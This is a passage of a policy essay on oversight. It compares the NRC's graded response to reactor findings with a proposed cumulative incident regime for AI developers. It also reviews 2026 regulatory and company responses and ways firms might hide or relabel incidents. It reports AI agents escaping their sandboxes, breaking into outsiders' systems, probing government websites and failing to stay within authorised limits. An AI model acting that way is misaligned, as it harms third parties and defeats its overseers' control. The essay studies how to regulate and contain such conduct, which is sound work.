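Small events still add up through the indicators. An unplanned emergency shutdown usually harms nobody, but under a long-standing indicator, more than three in 7,000 hours of operation give a White result and more than six give a Yellow one. This trigger is cumulative and accounts for operating time.

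Green findings can also add up, though they don't change a plant's column. Inspectors record a *cross-cutting theme* if a site has at least 20 findings in twelve months that involve human performance, or 12 that involve how its staff find and fix problems. They check twice a year, and a theme that appears in three consecutive assessments normally becomes a formal issue, which inspectors must follow up. If it persists, the NRC may ask for an assessment of the plant's safety culture, and eventually senior officials may meet the owner's board.

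A White or worse result counts in the matrix until an extra inspection confirms that the owner has dealt with it, however long that takes. If an indicator returns to Green before that inspection, the NRC opens a substitute finding that keeps the plant in its current column. A plant in Column 4 must also carry out its written commitments before it can leave, even if all the original findings are closed. The NRC may then watch it more closely for up to two years. Owners can appeal against the colour of a finding, but the finding still counts during the appeal.

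The extra inspections are automatic, but a shutdown requires a decision by officials. In Column 4, they must obtain the written commitments but need only consider an order. Placing a plant in Column 5 depends on their judgement, for instance that managers have repeatedly failed to fix known problems. In rare cases the agency's executive director can approve a *deviation*, a response that differs from the prescribed one, but must inform the commissioners, and the approval becomes public. The NRC has recorded 23 deviations since 2000, slightly less than one a year, so it has mostly followed the prescribed responses. A deviation in 2015 put the Monticello plant in Column 2 instead of Column 4. Under the current manual, deviations should change the response but not the column.

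Making the mild steps automatic is practical because few plants need them. Five of the country's 95 reactors were in the second column for 2025 (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors*).

### Why the NRC stopped adding White findings together

In January, the NRC's commissioners abolished the rule that three White results in one performance area put a plant in Column 3 (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). Such a plant now stays in Column 2, but its owner must look for causes that the results share. The change complicates citing the Action Matrix as a precedent for cumulative triggers, because the NRC weakened its own trigger after 25 years' experience with it.

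In NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), the staff argued that each White finding is of limited significance and that since 2015 no plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating them. They were also responding to an act of Congress and an order from President Trump, which told the agency to work more efficiently and reduce unnecessary burdens.

Two of the five commissioners opposed the change. Crowell suggested that a rule nobody had triggered for a decade might be working as intended (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*), and Marzano thought the decision premature (*Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*). The commissioners were also about to stop counting White findings that owners identified themselves, so three White findings might then be a better sign of decline than before.

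A decade without crossings could mean that the rule is useless or that it is an effective deterrent. Knowing whether owners with two White findings worked harder to avoid a third would help show which, but the staff paper does not examine this.

The same paper contains some of the best evidence for counting minor findings. An NRC review found that plants with a cross-cutting theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within the next year. They were also nearly twice as likely to have a *precursor*, an event that makes serious damage to the reactor core more likely. The first result is partly circular because inspectors' findings contribute to both the theme and the column. The precursor result is more persuasive because a separate NRC programme identifies precursors.

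The number of themes depended heavily on the threshold. Until the NRC tightened the criteria in 2015, four findings with the same detailed label in twelve months were enough for a theme. If the NRC had kept that threshold, plants would have had 89 themes since 2015, about half of them lasting only one assessment. Under the stricter criteria, plants crossed the threshold 12 times for a broad area and 6 times for a detailed label.

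The current threshold of twenty findings may mean something different next year. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes new screening criteria under which inspectors will document fewer findings of very low significance, so a plant will be less likely to reach twenty even if it is no safer than before. The commissioners have told the staff to reconsider that threshold.

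The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group, describes an automatic inspection that found problems an Arizona plant's owner had played down. When the plant's early results worsened, the owner blamed isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies. The plant moved to Column 2, and the extra inspectors who then arrived found several more problems of the kind the owner had called isolated. The plant eventually reached Column 4, and the owner replaced the senior managers. However, extra inspectors will find more problems almost anywhere, so an escalation rule should not treat everything they find as proof of further decline.

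### A ladder for AI companies

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes regulatory powers over AI modelled on those in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. A developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then examine the AI system and require every relevant developer, including those that had no incident, to fix the weakness it found.

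Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would write a detailed argument before releasing a system that it does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, without any need to count events. For example, a claim that agents cannot leave their sandbox would fail at the first escape, even a harmless one. However, the proposal applies only after public release and only to extreme threats, so it would have missed most of the intrusions of 2026. Ortega notes that developers could in principle also write such arguments for systems they use internally.

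A cumulative version could combine his powers with the NRC's graded steps. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| Step | Possible trigger | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Three unauthorised entries into outsiders' systems in six months, or two with the same apparent cause | Automatic | The regulator accepts the answer |
| Investigation | A fourth entry, or a recurrence after a declared repair | Automatic, unless a senior official publishes reasons to refrain | After six months, unless the official publishes reasons to extend it |
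| Outside audit | The investigation finds that one safeguard has failed repeatedly | The regulator, after a review | The auditor confirms that the repair works |
| Restriction, such as no hacking tests with an internet connection | The safeguard fails again, or the company obstructs the audit | The regulator, after hearing the company | After 90 days, unless renewed |
| Suspension of training or use | Evidence that the company cannot contain a model able to do serious harm | The head of the agency | After 14 days, unless renewed |

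The response to a single grave incident should still be able to start at any step. Unlike the NRC's, the last two steps expire by default, because they are expensive and the agency should have to justify renewing them. The record should remain after they expire. Nuclear plants keep the same equipment for decades, whereas an AI company may replace a model within months and say that the problem went with it. If the safeguard that failed is still in use, its tally of incidents should carry over to the next model.

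The company should be able to appeal against an audit or any stronger measure. Measures short of suspension could stay in force during the appeal, as NRC findings do. For a suspension, an independent panel should hear the company within a few days, because winning an appeal six months later would be worth little.

### What authorities did in 2026

The EU already has most of these steps. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The law does not link any of these steps to a specific number of incidents.

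Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says that the EU is "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fischer and Presta also describe an investigation. Legally, this is a request for information, which comes before any formal proceeding and does not establish that a company broke the law. Requests to providers of general-purpose models under Article 91 are binding, and a company that ignores one or gives a misleading answer can be fined. On the same day, the AI Office sent more than 30 companies separate requests about training data and copyright, unrelated to break-ins.

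The AI Office has not named the companies that received the safety requests. According to Constantin, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and that the AI Office had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has described the recipients only as providers of the most advanced models. She said the requests cover, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which fits the summer's incidents.

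American authorities have mostly asked questions too.

| Authority | Step | Status in the autumn of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Binding requests for information | No formal proceeding announced |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency | Inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers | Open; an official confirmed it to Reuters on 30 September |
| California's attorney general | Subpoena to OpenAI | A compulsory demand for evidence, not a charge |
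| US Congress | A Senate inquiry into OpenAI, and several bills | No federal duty to report AI safety incidents |
| White House | Accord with six technology companies, signed on 29 September | Voluntary and legally unenforceable |

Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face. If so, the inquiry can't be a response to that intrusion or to the series of incidents that followed. The Associated Press reported that the White House accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These could help catch a pattern of minor incidents, but a company that ignores the accord faces no legal penalty.

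The best-known proposal in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, predates the incidents. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would make developers submit advanced systems to a government testing programme before release, and would fine those that did not comply at least $1 million a day. It would not set a threshold for accumulated incidents, and it has not become law. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, as the early incident-reporting bills of 2024 did at the end of the last Congress.

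### The companies' pauses

The companies themselves took the strongest measures of 2026. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

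OpenAI went further after an agent got out of its sandbox on 20 September. It said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI said training would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

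It is hard to tell whether the companies acted because of the series or would have acted after the Hugging Face intrusion alone. One clue is that OpenAI paused more work after the September escape, which its monitors caught quickly, than after July's much more damaging intrusion. If managers had considered each event separately, the larger pause would more naturally have followed the July intrusion.

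There are other explanations, though. OpenAI's newest model had far stronger hacking capabilities, and on 1 September the company had rated it at the highest risk level in its own safety rules. The Associated Press linked the September pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Public pressure had also grown by then.

The AI Office's requests are also ambiguous. They reportedly went to Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the Hugging Face intrusion, so that intrusion alone did not determine who received them. But their timing may only reflect when the AI Office gained its powers. The intrusion probably prompted most of the responses, and the later cases probably broadened them.

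Records written before the decisions would be much better evidence than explanations given afterwards. Minutes might show whether managers discussed earlier incidents or only the latest one, and a draft rule for pausing would show whether anybody was counting incidents. The attorney general's subpoena might produce such records. Comparing companies would also help. If a developer with no intrusion of its own paused similar work because of its competitors' incidents, the series must have had some influence.

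### Four ways to stay below a threshold

Developers see most incidents before anyone else does. A company that wants to avoid an audit can hide an incident, or avoid learning of it by keeping few logs. It can split a cluster by giving each break-in its own narrow cause, or relabel a break-in as a test result. It can also file so many trivial reports that the regulator takes months to reach the important one.

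Relabelling has happened in ordinary cybersecurity. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its *bug bounty* programme, which rewards researchers for reporting weaknesses, and had them sign papers saying they had taken no data. The company was already answering FTC questions about an earlier breach, so a second one would have looked like a pattern. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime.

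Even honest people argue more about labels as a threshold gets closer. The NRC's inspectors used to choose among 23 detailed labels for the weakness behind a finding, and often more than one fitted. The staff paper reports that inspectors and owners spent more time on this choice when a site was near the threshold for a theme. The NRC now uses three broad labels, which leaves less to argue about but gives owners less guidance on what to fix. An AI regulator could similarly count every unauthorised entry under one heading and leave the detailed cause to investigators.

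A 2025 simulation by Cebrian and colleagues compared four policies for a regulator that receives more reports than it can handle: taking them in order of arrival, picking at random, taking the highest-priority ones first, and balancing priority with coverage of different kinds of risk. The last two dealt better with severe risks, particularly those that experts had reported, but could discourage ordinary users from reporting.

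The researchers checked the results against several real datasets, including one of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, over 150,000 of them classified as risky. This makes the volume of reports realistic, but the model did not include a company that deliberately floods the regulator with reports. Such a company would do best against a supervisor who read reports in order of arrival. A sensible defence would be to read the most serious reports first and reserve perhaps a fifth of staff time for a random sample of the rest.

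### Injury targets

Workplace injuries can go unreported when people have a reason to keep the count low. Glenn Pransky and colleagues (1999) interviewed workers doing similar jobs at three industrial sites. Fewer than 5 per cent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30 per cent had lost time or had their duties restricted because of one. Workers gave fear of reprisal as one reason for not reporting, and the managers' goal of no reported injuries had created obstacles to reporting.

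In a larger study, Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with insurance records for the same workers. At companies with a poor safety climate, 81 per cent of the injuries that belonged in the logs were missing, compared with 47 per cent at companies with a good one. A regulator who relied on the logs could easily have ranked the worse companies as safer.

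Some employers limit medical treatment to keep down the number of injuries they record. American companies must record an injury that needs more than first aid. In a 2009 survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said they had been pressured to give workers too little treatment so that the injury would not have to be recorded. An AI company with a threshold for "intrusions" might similarly avoid crossing it by classifying some of them as "unexpected connections".

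### What aviation does

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 it handed the reports to NASA, which cannot punish pilots and removes their names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The programme now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

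In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected aviation staff who reported promptly, punished those who failed to report, and made it an offence for officials to reveal who had reported. Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from an international aviation safety group. Flying is very unlikely to have become 65 times as dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from a greater willingness to report. Because the law introduced protections and penalties together, the figures can't show how much each contributed.

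Confidential reports help regulators learn about hazards but are a poor way to count them. NASA warns that the number of reports on a problem does not show how common it is, and an anonymous report cannot be counted toward a particular company's total. AI regulation would therefore need a confidential channel for engineers who notice a weakness and a compulsory one for companies to report their own incident counts.

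### Making honest reports worthwhile

A company has less reason to hide an incident if reporting it promptly reduces the penalty. The NRC's decision to leave out White findings that owners identify themselves follows this logic. The staff thought about a fifth of White findings over the past decade might have qualified. They conceded that the exemption could mask declining performance and lead to arguments about who found a problem first. An AI rule could avoid the masking by keeping two tallies, so that a promptly reported incident would count in full toward an information request or an investigation, but not toward a fine.

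Protection should also depend on the company stopping the danger. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed crack inspections on 46 aircraft. It reported this under a programme that spares airlines penalties for violations they disclose, but then flew those aircraft on another 1,451 flights before completing the checks. The FAA sought a $10.2 million penalty, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. An AI company that reports an escape and resumes the same test the next morning should similarly lose its protection.

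Penalties deter concealment only if companies are likely enough to be caught. Suppose that reporting a fifth incident would bring an audit costing €5 million, and that hiding it carries a 10 per cent chance of being caught. A company that cares only about money would hide the incident unless the fine exceeded €50 million. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be €30 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion, so the chance of being caught would have to rise to about 17 per cent. If prompt reporting reduced the cost of the audit to €1 million, a chance of just over 3 per cent would be enough. Combining penalties with protection for companies that report promptly therefore works better than either measure alone.

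Outside auditors can raise the chance of discovery and estimate how much a company misses. Suppose a company finds 12 break-ins in its logs, and an auditor who searches the same logs independently finds 10, including 6 that the company found. This suggests that the company finds about 60 per cent of break-ins, so its 12 imply a true total of about 20. The real number is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones. A regulator could use the estimate to correct the company's count, and to treat a company that reports 60 per cent of its incidents differently from one that reports 10 per cent, even if both report the same number.

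The auditor needs logs, so a rule would have to require companies to keep them for at least as long as the time window. Auditors who depend on these companies for their income may also be reluctant to find problems. The regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and charging the company for the work.
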